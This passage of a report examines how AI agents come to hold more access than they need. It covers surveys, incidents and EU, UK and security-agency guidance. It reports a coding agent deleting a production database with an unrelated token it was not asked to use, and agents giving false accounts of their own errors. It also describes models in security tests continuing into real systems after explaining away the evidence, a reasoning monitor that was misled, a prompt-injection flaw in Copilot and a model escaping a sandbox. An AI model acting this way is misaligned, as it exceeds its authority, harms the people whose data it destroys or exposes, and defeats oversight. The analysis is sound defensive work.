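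Cequence reports that 94% of respondents to the same survey were confident their agents had no more access than necessary, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. The rest relied on broad standing permissions. This gap is more informative than the 65% because it shows that a manager's confidence is a poor measure of an agent's access.

A second survey, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), found similar results. In it, 53% of organisations said that agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and 47% said they had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Zenity, which commissioned the survey, sells agent security, as does the first survey's sponsor, so the agreement between the two surveys is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers would be.

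The largest of these surveys covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of them let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. This measures a change in supervision rather than in access. An agent with narrow permissions may be safe to run unsupervised, and people approve most requests anyway.

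In the same survey, about a quarter of organisations said an agent had connected to a system without security approval. Similar shares said an agent had reached data it should not have seen, or had started an action nobody had approved. While 84% said they could see how their AI systems access data and other systems, only 49% said they could audit every action an agent takes. The rest would struggle to work out which permissions their agents use, let alone which they need. Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, but only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least chosen option.

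### Why access accumulates

Excess access may go unnoticed in normal use, so nobody has an immediate reason to remove it. Dark Reading explains that a service often requests every permission it might ever use at the start, so that it won't have to request more later. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that organisations plan to restrict a new agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". By then people depend on the agent and don't want to disrupt it.

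Coarse permissions add to excess access even when developers take some care. Yeboah-Duako and Datta found that nearly 89% of the applications they studied used a single policy for all their functions. In one task-management application, each of the five functions needed one permission but received all six of the application's permissions, so the function that listed tasks could also delete them. General-purpose agents have the same problem on a larger scale, because their tasks vary more.

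Permissions also outlast the reason for granting them. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that request more scopes as they gain features but keep them all when developers drop a feature. Yeboah-Duako and Datta found an application with 126 permissions for an image-recognition service that its code never called. In another, 517 of the 570 permissions belonged to a software deployment tool that the application didn't use while running.

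Access can grow without any action by the operator, because many developers use ready-made policies that the cloud provider maintains. In December 2021, Amazon accidentally added permission to read stored files to a policy meant to let its support staff see only descriptions of the files.

An expiry date would remove some of this access automatically, but many credentials last a long time. Microsoft found that more than 45% of organisations had access keys that nobody had replaced for at least six months. GitHub's workflow tokens are a better model because each one stops working when its job ends.

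Someone also has to be responsible for reviewing the access that remains. The Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by Zenity found that only 15% of organisations had a defined owner for more than three-quarters of their agents. The most common answer was that between 26% and 50% of agents had one. Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) reports that agents often use human or shared identities. An agent that uses an employee's account inherits all the access that employee has accumulated, and an administrator can't reduce the account's permissions for the agent without also reducing them for the employee.

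## Incidents in which excess access widened the damage

In April 2026 a coding agent caused harm by using a token that had nothing to do with its task. In other incidents, thieves used tokens that belonged to AI products, and models in security tests used an internet connection that nobody had meant to leave open. The published accounts are detailed enough to compare the access each system had with the access its task needed, although most come from companies with a reputation to protect.

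### PocketOS and Railway

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The database held its live data and was hosted by Railway.

PocketOS's founder published an account while the data still seemed lost. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, events went like this:

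1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment where developers try out changes, and ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's name for a unit of storage. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
4. It sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production data. This took nine seconds.

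When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent generated an apology stating that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That text is weak evidence of what went wrong, since Zhong and colleagues found that agents sometimes give false accounts of their own mistakes. But Railway confirms the deletion request and its own response to it.

The staging task did not need the power to delete production data, and nothing in Crane's account suggests that it needed this token. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains for PocketOS's services, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. In Crane's view, every Railway token gave full control because Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource.

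Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the token had more access than the work required. The token was account-scoped, so it gave access to everything in every workspace its owner belonged to. But Abdelwahab writes that "the right scope existed", and blames the page where users create tokens for not making the choice obvious.

### Which narrower tokens existed

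Railway's documentation settles part of this disagreement. As it stood in January 2026, three months before the deletion, Railway's *Public API Reference* described personal tokens, team tokens and project tokens. The last two rows below are both project tokens, made for different environments:

| Token | What it could reach | Enough for the domain work? | Able to delete the production database? |
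|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Everything its owner could reach | Yes | Yes |
| Team | All of one team's resources | Probably | Yes, if the team owned the database |
| Project, for production | One environment in one project | Probably not | Apparently |
| Project, for staging | One environment in one project | Not for production domains | No, according to the documentation |

Crane was therefore wrong that Railway had no tokens limited by environment or resource, but right that it had none limited by operation.

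The entries about domains and deletion rest partly on users' reports. In seanbnu's thread *Railway CLI returns "Unauthorized" on add --repo and domain*, from about a month before the incident, a volunteer explained that project tokens can't attach custom domains. This diagnosis doesn't fully fit the facts, because the session that failed to add a domain could still confirm who the user was, and according to Railway's current documentation, *Public API*, a project token can't retrieve its owner's name and email address. The evidence on deletion is from September 2026, when 0xsikipon complained in *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes* that project tokens could create, update and delete volumes but not rename them.

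If both reports are right and also describe Railway as it was in April, the company's defence is weak. A project token for production would have been useless for the domain work but could still have deleted the database. A team token would probably have worked for the domain changes, but it would also have given access to the database. PocketOS needed a token that could only edit domains, which Railway didn't offer.

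PocketOS could still have removed its agent's access. It could have revoked the token after each domain change, stored it where the agent could not read it, run the agent in an isolated copy of the system with only the files for the staging task, or blocked the agent's connections to Railway's API. Any of these steps would have stopped this request unless the agent had found another credential, and none depended on how Railway designs its tokens. If the staging work did need a Railway credential, a project token for staging should have been enough.

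### Why a shorter tool list would not have helped

The agent sent the deletion request with an ordinary command-line program of the kind coding agents routinely run. It had no special tool for deleting databases. An operator who reviewed its tool list beforehand would have found tools for reading files and running commands, and would probably have approved both. Removing every Railway tool would not have stopped the request, because the agent did not use one.

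Removing the command tool would have prevented the deletion, but a coding agent needs to run commands to test its code. The excess was in the agent's effective authority, which included the permissions granted by the forgotten token.

This also weakens one of Railway's recommendations. Abdelwahab advises users to connect agents through Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens for chosen workspaces and projects and offers only a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". The server is an improvement for an agent that has no other route to Railway, but an agent that can also run commands and read an old token can bypass it. An operator who adopts the server therefore still has to find and revoke the old tokens.

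### Instructions, delays and backups

PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules. The rule the agent quoted afterwards prohibited destructive git commands (commands to the software that tracks versions of code) unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume is not a git command, so the deletion violated the rule's intent but not its wording. Crane also quotes Cursor's documentation, which describes guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments, but these did not stop the deletion.

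Railway gave people who deleted a volume in its dashboard 48 hours to change their mind, but this safeguard did not cover the API, where deletions took effect at once.

The two sides disagree most about backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared with it, and that the newest copy PocketOS could recover was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

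Abdelwahab replies that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. Railway restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), which quotes Crane's confirmation of 27 April. Crane's original post therefore overstates the permanent loss, but not the disruption that weekend.

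Recovery worked better here than any other safeguard, but a customer could not have counted on it. About a month earlier, a user who had wiped a production database asked for help in a forum thread titled *URGENT* and was told that Railway had no internal snapshots or disaster backups it could restore from in such situations. In mid-2026, Railway sent persone950 an automated reply in the thread *Database Recovery*, stating that the company doesn't recover data lost through users' own actions. These answers are hard to reconcile with the recovery for PocketOS, whose founder had complained in a widely read post.

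Railway quickly fixed the most dangerous part. Its *Changelog #0288* announced that deletions through the API could also be undone for 48 hours. This protects every customer, including those who are careless with their tokens, with almost no loss of convenience.

The tokens have changed less. The current documentation still lists no dashboard token limited to particular operations. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, dimau asked in August 2026 for a read-only token to give an agent, and the accepted answer was that none existed. The suggested alternative was to instruct the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, a safeguard much like the one that had already failed at PocketOS.

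There are partial workarounds. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* lists a viewer role that an outside application can request through OAuth for projects the user selects. According to a reply to mariocodesforfun in *API Token Read Only Access*, a token should inherit its owner's role in the workspace, so an operator could create a separate user with a limited role and generate the agent's token from that account.

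Forgotten tokens are now a little easier to find on Railway. Until November 2026, only the person who created a workspace token could see or revoke it. Railway then gave workspace administrators a list of all workspace tokens (*Changelog #0315*, 2026). But the token at PocketOS belonged to an account rather than a workspace, so it would probably not have appeared on such a list.

### Salesloft Drift

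In the Salesloft Drift breach, attackers stole the access tokens of an AI product that had not itself malfunctioned. Drift is a chat product that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift's owner, Salesloft, held a token for each connection. Google's threat researchers reported that the attackers used the stolen tokens to export data from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August 2025, and estimated that the theft could have affected more than 700 organisations.

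The thieves bypassed the chatbot and any filter on it, so what they could take depended on what each customer had allowed Drift to read. A product that passes on sales enquiries needs to look up a contact and record a new one. At Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, the thieves also took the text of customer support cases. Cloudflare searched that text and found 104 of its own API tokens.

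A sales chatbot seems to have no need for old support cases. Customers could have reduced the damage by withholding those records from the integration, or by deleting passwords and tokens from a case once they had solved the problem. Deleting the secrets would have helped even if Drift had a good reason to read support cases, and would also have kept them from a thief who came in through another product. Neither step would have protected the contact details that Drift did need.

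Okta, which sells login services, reported that attackers tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Drift kept all its access, but attackers could not use the token from any other address. For access that a product needs, this restriction can protect better than a narrower scope.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. This ended the access, but the thieves still had the data, including passwords for other services that they had found in the records. Each customer had to replace those passwords separately.

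### Vercel and Context.ai

A similar chain of access led to a breach in April 2026 at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. An employee had connected Context.ai, a third-party AI tool, to a company Google account with an "Allow All" grant. Attackers compromised Context.ai and, according to Vercel's security bulletin (Vercel, 2026), used that access to take over the employee's Google account and then the employee's Vercel account. From there they reached an internal environment and read customers' environment variables, the settings that an application loads when it runs, which often include passwords and keys.

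The employee may have needed the tool to read some documents or messages, but the work probably did not require everything "Allow All" covered. A narrower grant would have given the attackers less access to start with, and Vercel's administrators could have prevented employees from approving such broad requests. It is less certain that a narrower grant would have stopped the breach, because the bulletin only outlines how the attackers turned the tool's access into control of the whole Google account.

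The environment variables offer stronger evidence, because Vercel stored them in two ways. If a customer marked a variable as sensitive, nobody could read its value back through Vercel. Other variables could be decrypted to plain text. The attackers read some of these, but Vercel found no evidence that they had accessed the ones marked sensitive.

This is close to a natural experiment, since the same attackers were in the same systems at the same time. The comparison is imperfect because the attackers may not have tried to read the sensitive variables, and a lack of evidence in the logs doesn't prove that nobody read them. Still, the result is what one would expect if removing permission to read a value protects it.

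When a customer marks a variable as sensitive, an application can still use it when it runs, and the customer loses only the ability to look the value up later. But customers had to choose this setting, and evidently many did not. After the breach, Vercel advised customers to replace any API keys, tokens and database credentials in variables without the mark, so a "non-sensitive" variable could still hold a secret. The company has since promised stronger defaults.

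Vercel also warned customers that deleting a project would not make them safe. A stolen database password, for example, works until somebody changes it at the database. Other companies may have had to replace credentials too, because the compromise of Context.ai's Google application could have affected hundreds of users at many organisations.

### A credential for builds only

In October 2026, attackers breached Railway after obtaining a credential that its build servers used. No AI product held the excess access, but the case shows that a permission can allow more than its owner intended. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), Railway intended the credential only for completing builds. But another internal system accepted it as a trusted client, which let the attackers read records of other customers' builds, including some of their variables. The credential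 could also be used to fetch saved copies of source code, and the attackers copied Railway's own code this way.

By the end of the attack, the attackers had decrypted variables from up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Cooper and colleagues believe the attackers were looking for AI service credentials, which they could sell.

The records also contained GitHub tokens, each of which could only read a single repository, so a thief could have used one to copy that repository's code but not to change it. The build credential, by contrast, gave access to several systems because those systems did not check what it was for. To find out what a credential allows, an operator has to test it on the systems that might accept it, as well as read its description.

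Monitoring detected the attack, but an alert about unusual requests only reached an engineer six and a half hours after the attackers first broke in. Railway replaced the credential that afternoon and restricted what its build servers could reach. The attackers then came back by a second route. Cooper and colleagues say the copied source code helped the attackers find weaknesses and move quickly.

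### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a person's emails, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs disclosed it in June 2025. An email from a stranger could cause Copilot to send private information out of the company without the user clicking anything. As with the GitHub leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated, researchers found this flaw. Microsoft fixed it and said it had affected no customers, so the case is evidence of how much an attacker could have taken, not of actual damage.

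The amount of data at risk depended on what Copilot could read. Copilot has the same access rights as the person using it, so the possible leak was far larger for an executive than for a new employee, and larger still in a company that had left its shared folders open to all staff. The same flaw therefore put less data at risk in companies that had managed their permissions well beforehand.

Copilot's main purpose is to search everything a user can open, so much of this access was generally necessary. But answering a single question rarely requires both a stranger's email and a confidential file. Leaving outside mail out of searches about internal documents would have kept the hostile text away from those documents. Meta's Rule of Two also supports this separation, because Copilot combined untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out. The restriction would inconvenience users who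 do need both, for instance to compare a supplier's email with the contract.

Excluding certain folders from Copilot's searches would have helped differently. The attack would still have worked, but it could not have exposed those folders.

Microsoft already had a filter to detect planted instructions, but the researchers got past it. Microsoft fixed the flaw by changing the product, which no customer could have done, and only after someone reported it. Narrower read permissions, however, would have limited the possible loss during the months when only Aim Labs and Microsoft knew about the flaw.

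### Security tests with the internet left open

AI companies test whether their models can break into computer systems, so they know what safeguards a model needs before release. In one kind of exercise, the model has to find hidden text on a fictional company's computers. An outside partner built some of these exercises for Anthropic. They were supposed to run without internet access, and the models were told in their prompts that they had none, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

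Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The incidents involved four models and seven test runs. In the most serious case that Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identified in July, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

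The models did not need the internet, since the designers had intended the exercise to work without it. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as planned. This is a stronger claim than anyone can make about Vercel or Salesloft, because the models could reach the outside systems only through the open connection.

But Anthropic and its partner had already decided to remove this access. They failed because they did not confirm that it was gone. The July report lists checks that could have helped, including carefully testing every possible path to the internet before the exercises began. An operator who withdraws a permission should likewise attempt the forbidden action and check that it fails.

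Proper isolation can also fail. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Some tests need an internet connection, in which case the operator can at most limit which addresses the model can reach. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, where the model also took unauthorised actions.

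The models' own restraint was unreliable. In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had been told that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. It revised this view in September, finding that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and that they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

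Anthropic tested this by restarting the runs from chosen points and changing the evidence the model received. Claude Mythos 5 generally continued when the signs of a real system were clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable. An internal research model had stopped on its own during the original incident after it identified its target as real. It continued in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

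In a simulated version of the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement in a short time, but 30% is far too high for an operator who has left a connection open by mistake.

Other safeguards might have succeeded. Anthropic had deliberately switched off its usual protections against misuse, because the tests measure what a model can do without them. When it later ran several monitors on records of the three incidents it had studied most closely, the results varied:

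- The new monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.
- The classifiers that Anthropic ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents.
- The auto mode classifier would have blocked two.
- A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated.

These are good results for monitoring, although catching an incident that has already been studied is easier than catching the next one. They also complicate the idea that safeguards can always make up for access an operator leaves in place. A test of raw ability has to run without some of the usual safeguards, so isolation was nearly the only protection.

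By the end of July, Anthropic had been able to contact two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity. Anthropic itself discovered the first three incidents only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. That search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and the fourth incident had occurred during those runs in January.

### What incident reports leave out

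*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a much larger collection from the security company Cyera, covers 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker, so PocketOS was not alone. But Cyera sells products for AI security and data minimisation, and it benefits from the impression that such failures are common. The collection also leaves out agents that had the same access and did no harm, and the count doesn't show how many of the cases involved access the agent didn't need.

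To estimate how often excess access leads to damage, we would need to know how many systems have it and for how long. Even Anthropic's unusually complete records don't give a clear rate. Its July search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but that total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, not just those with an open connection. The later search covered roughly 481 million records of many kinds and confirmed seven harmful runs, or about one in 69 million. The two rates differ almost 3,000-fold because the searches counted different things, and neither measures the risk of leaving a connection open.

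Cases in which limited access prevented damage are even harder to count. If an agent tries to delete a database and the server refuses, the operator may see one line in a log, and has little reason to publish it. Okta's account of the token that didn't work is a rare exception, and it became public only because the same attack had succeeded at so many other companies. Deletions stopped by approval prompts or filters also tend to go unreported. Incident reports therefore can't show whether removing access prevents more damage than guarding it with prompts and filters.

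Many thefts also go unreported because nobody detects them. Copying a database leaves it unchanged, so a theft is harder to notice than a deletion, which attracts attention within minutes. Public cases therefore probably overrepresent destructive mistakes by agents and underrepresent leaks, which depend more on permission to read data than on permission to delete it.

It is also uncertain what would have happened without the excess access, though usually less so for accidents than for attacks. The agent at PocketOS wasn't trying to destroy the company's data, and if it had found no token, it might have reported the credential problem. An attacker who finds one route closed will look for another, as Railway learned in October after it had replaced the stolen credential. The security agencies' joint guidance can stipulate what a narrower permission would have prevented in its invented case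 about a procurement agent. In a real breach, investigators can establish which permission the attacker used, but they have to guess what the attacker would have tried without it.

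## What laws, regulators and security agencies ask for

In the European Union and the UK, an organisation may not hold personal data it doesn't need, however well it guards that data. This duty applies whether or not anyone has shown that removing data prevents more damage than guarding it, a question incident reports leave open. Most other official texts about agents are advice, which is evidence of what experienced regulators and security agencies believe. These texts consistently recommend narrow access but don't clearly rank it above other safeguards.

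### Three articles of the GDPR

The GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), binds controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data. Article 5(1)(c) requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, so a controller must define the purpose before deciding what an agent may read. An explanatory recital adds that a controller should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. For example, an agent that can book a meeting room from a headcount doesn't need the attendees' names, even if they would be convenient.

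The word "adequate" also sets a lower limit on how much data is used. An agent that assesses a benefit claim from half the file could break the same rule as one that reads too much.

Article 25 of the GDPR applies data minimisation to system design. The controller can consider cost, risk and the state of the art when it chooses its measures, but by default it must process only the data each purpose needs. This rule covers how much data the controller collects, how extensively it processes the data, how long it stores the data and how accessible the data is, so it also concerns permissions. An agent that can open every customer's file while it handles one customer's complaint is hard to reconcile with Article 25, even if it never opens the others.

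Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk. Its examples include encryption, regular testing and the ability to restore data after an incident. Article 5 lists security and minimisation as separate principles and makes the controller responsible for both. A clinic that encrypts twenty years of records it no longer needs may satisfy Article 32 and still break Article 5(1)(c). Nothing in these articles lets a controller substitute stronger security for minimisation, whereas the payment card standard sometimes allows substitutes for its own requirements.

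For personal data, the law puts removal first. The controller may hold only the data it needs for its purpose, and must protect that data under the security rules. But the GDPR barely applies to a token that can delete source code, or to an agent that can read contract terms that contain no personal data. Its effect also depends on how the controller words the purpose. A company that offers "an assistant that helps with anything in your inbox" could argue that the assistant needs nearly every message.

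### What changed in 2026

Two EU reforms have confusingly similar names. One, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

The Digital Omnibus, a separate proposal from the Digital Omnibus on AI, would amend the GDPR but has not become law. The Council of the EU, which represents member state governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026) and still has to reach agreement with the European Parliament. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the Council would keep the current definition of personal data and clarify the rules on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names and other direct identifiers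 with codes. A narrower definition would leave less data subject to the minimisation rule.

*AI* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, calls the Council's position a highly controversial change that creates "massive loopholes for AI". The GDPR's existing duties continue to apply until the two institutions agree on a text.

### The UK regulator's report

The UK GDPR has the same wording on minimisation as the EU's, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces it. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the ICO's January 2026 report on agentic AI, is not formal guidance. The ICO left its regulatory expectations to a later code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

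In the chapter, however, the ICO says that organisations should not give an agent access to information "just because it might be useful in the future", and must have a justifiable reason for the agent to use it. The ICO compares this with least privilege. It also warns that organisations could defeat the necessity test by defining their purposes too broadly, to cover everything an agent might do.

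The people the ICO consulted disagreed about how much access to give:

- Many wanted the user or organisation to choose in advance what an agent could reach for a specific purpose.
- Some suggested opening up more information once the agent had proved that it worked correctly.
- Others preferred to give it a wide range of information from the start, because context helps an agent perform better and personalise its results.

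The ICO accepts that open-ended, personalised agents may make compliance harder, but it does not relax the rule for that reason. It says organisations have to develop tools to manage access. That is reasonable as a statement of the law, but the ICO itself says it is unclear which technical measures will achieve both good performance and appropriate processing.

An agent can also create personal data that nobody gave it, for instance by inferring from a shopping history that someone is pregnant. The ICO expects organisations to assess whether their agents could infer sensitive information, and suggests technical measures to restrict such inferences. This partly addresses the gap that Surapani and colleagues identified, in which harmless items become revealing once an agent combines them.

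### The Spanish regulator's guidance

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, illustrates necessity with an example in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). An organisation wants to know whether one of its employees is on the guest list for an event. An agent could download the list, but it would then process every other guest's data. It could instead ask the organiser whether that one person is on the list. The AEPD points out that a human assistant would face the same choice, so the data needed depends on how the organisation designs the task and what instructions it gives.

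Minimisation can also apply to each step within a task. When an agent answers an email, the step that checks the draft's grammar doesn't need the recipient's name, while the step that sends the message needs the name but doesn't need to analyse the content. A developer who passes the whole message to both steps gives each more than it needs, even though the task as a whole needs all of it.

The AEPD's main measures would work like this:

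- **Access policies.** The organisation decides which services and data stores the agents can reach for each processing activity, and makes sure the restrictions work. An agent that answers questions about regulations doesn't need the web if the organisation already keeps an up-to-date collection of them.
- **Filtering.** Software removes unnecessary personal data from documents before the agent reads them. It can also check data as it passes between steps or leaves for an outside service, possibly with the help of a small language model.
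- **Memory limits.** The organisation separates the agent's memory by task, case or user, sets deadlines for deletion, and can switch off lasting memory for risky steps.

To show why memory needs limits, the AEPD describes a customer service agent that stores past complaints to improve later answers. If all customers share one memory, somebody could use a planted instruction to extract information about another customer. The guidance distinguishes between switching memory off and telling the model in a prompt to ignore what it has stored. The prompt leaves the information in place.

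The AEPD also adopts the Rule of Two, which it traces to a 2021 rule for browser software, and presents it as a minimum for all agents. It would not allow an agent that answers emails automatically to combine all three properties without supervision. But it describes the rule as focused on cybersecurity, and separately requires minimisation and checks that the data is accurate and up to date.

The guidance calls least privilege the basic principle for managing an agent's rights, but it doesn't rank its many measures, which also include human supervision, reversible actions and audits. For personal data, the lack of a ranking makes little difference, because minimisation is already a legal duty and an organisation can't substitute supervision for it.

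The AEPD does not assume that agents always process more data than people. If an agent takes over travel bookings from an office assistant and consults the same services, the data processing may not change. An agent could even improve privacy by handling sensitive details that a human employee would otherwise have to see.

### Advice from six security agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies go further than the data protection regulators in joint guidance published in May 2026. They say organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They call strict least privilege critical because an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce.

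They also question whether some tasks need an agent at all, and suggest that organisations consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes where possible, since this may be less risky than automating them. If nobody reads a weekly report, for example, cancelling it removes the need for an agent with access to the sales database. This reduces risk more than any permission system could, but someone has to be willing to admit that the report is useless.

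The agencies use the example of a procurement agent to show how excess access can combine with weak oversight. An organisation deploys the agent to manage purchase approvals and communicate with suppliers. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at the start. Other agents gradually begin to trust its outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits its privileges, which are enough to change contracts and approve payments. The actions trigger no alerts, and the audit logs look legitimate because the actions appear under a trusted identity, which delays detection.

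Narrower access would have stopped much of the attack in this scenario. A tool with a minor role should not have inherited the power to change contracts, and the agent may not have needed that power either. But the agent's job included approving purchases, so removing unneeded access would not have stopped every fraudulent payment. The system would still have needed a payment limit or a human check on large sums. Relying on monitoring alone would also be risky, because misuse of a permission can produce the same log entry as legitimate use.

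In another scenario, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds an outside supplier's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants it broad access at start-up. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions instead of checking each request. The attacker can then use sensitive account functions and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A permission that was correct at start-up can be wrong by the time an agent uses it, which supports the case for just-in-time access.

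Besides advising on privileges, the agencies call for overlapping layers of security, including input filters, isolation, monitoring, human approval and rollback, so that no single failure exposes the whole system. The guidance does not rank these layers or say that removing access should come first. Its conclusion describes governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight as "essential prerequisites", and its appendix lists least privilege among the things an organisation should have in place before it introduces agents.

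The agencies come closest to setting an order for controls in their advice on timing. They recommend starting with limited access and autonomy, then expanding both in stages as evidence accumulates. This is consistent with removing unneeded access first, but it also allows an organisation to add filters and monitoring at the same time.

The guidance counts as one piece of evidence rather than six because it is the agencies' shared judgement. Its scenarios are invented, and it includes no measurements comparing least privilege with other safeguards. The agencies probably know of incidents that the public doesn't, so their opinion deserves weight, but outsiders can't check the basis for it.

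The agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks is also far stricter than current practice, judging by the survey Zorz reported, in which most organisations had relaxed human approval. The agencies seem to expect some organisations to go further, because they also explain how to handle high-impact actions, such as deleting critical records. They say these actions should require human approval, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is needed.

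### A supplier's view

Microsoft, which sells AI agents and the software that controls their access, published similar advice in July 2026. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named owner and roles that match small units of work, such as drafting a ticket. It also recommends separating read and write roles, and granting higher privileges only for as long as a step requires them.

The guidance describes how an agent's access tends to grow. A team gives the agent a broad read role because the first use seems harmless. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so the team adds write access, again granting more than it intended, and nobody redesigns the role. For agents that use several services, Microsoft recommends analysing combined permissions as well as individual roles.

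It also warns against substituting prompts, or assurances that an agent will do only certain things, for firm authorisation limits. The systems behind the tools should check permissions again on every call. OWASP gives the same advice, and Railway's October breach shows why it matters.

Microsoft's plan for the next 30 to 90 days is to list all agent identities, remove broad roles, introduce narrow ones, and require approved tools and full audit logs before expanding deployments. Removing access comes early in the list, but Microsoft does not say that the order is deliberate. The plan also involves cleaning up agents that are already running, which implies that many organisations have deployed them with too much access.

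Microsoft sells identity and monitoring products, and this advice would lead many customers to buy them. But it also sells agents, so it has little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of giving them broad access. That makes its recommendation to restrict agents more persuasive, though neither Microsoft nor the security agencies give figures for how much restricting them helps.

### Keeping enough records

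The same texts that call for less data also call for detailed logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend recording prompts, tool calls, memory use, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically and that their providers keep any logs they control for at least six months. High-risk systems include many used for credit, hiring and medical devices.

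Minimisation allows such records but limits what goes into them and how long they last. The AEPD recommends keeping only what is essential for traceability and security, replacing users' names with codes, and setting expiry dates. It warns that logs can also become a profile of the employees who use an agent.

A single request may pass through a language model, a search service and several tools, each of which could keep its own copy. The AEPD's most useful suggestion is that a shared component, such as the model, record only where a request came from and its type. The organisation can then keep the content in one log for that processing activity, with its own access and deletion rules. This reduces the number of copies while keeping the content available to investigators.

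Microsoft's list of log entries includes the agent's identity and role, the resource it opened, the action it took, the time, the user it acted for, and a code that links related steps. These details would show that an agent opened and forwarded a customer's file, without copying the file's contents into the log. They would be less helpful in a case of prompt injection, where the investigator needs the text that misled the agent. A sensible compromise is to keep the full text for a short time, in a store that few people can open, and the basic record for longer.

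The security agencies want agents to have no write access to logs, and want a person to review any request to delete them, since an attacker may try to erase the evidence. But data protection law requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. Organisations can meet both requirements if a scheduled process that the agent can't control deletes old entries under a policy a person has approved.

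### Sensitive data for bias tests

Testing for bias creates a sharper conflict, because it may require the data that the law protects most strictly. The GDPR generally prohibits processing special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex is not one of these categories, so a lender can compare rejection rates for women and men if it follows the ordinary rules, including minimisation, but it also needs an exception to compare them by ethnic group.

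The AI Act originally made an exception that let companies developing high-risk systems process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus on AI replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI. The European Union reasons that bias can arise from how an organisation uses a system, and in systems outside the high-risk category, such as some that assess applications for public permits.

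Article 4a allows sensitive data only where it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and sets six conditions. For a lender testing a credit model, they might work out as follows:

| Condition | What the lender would do |
|---|---|
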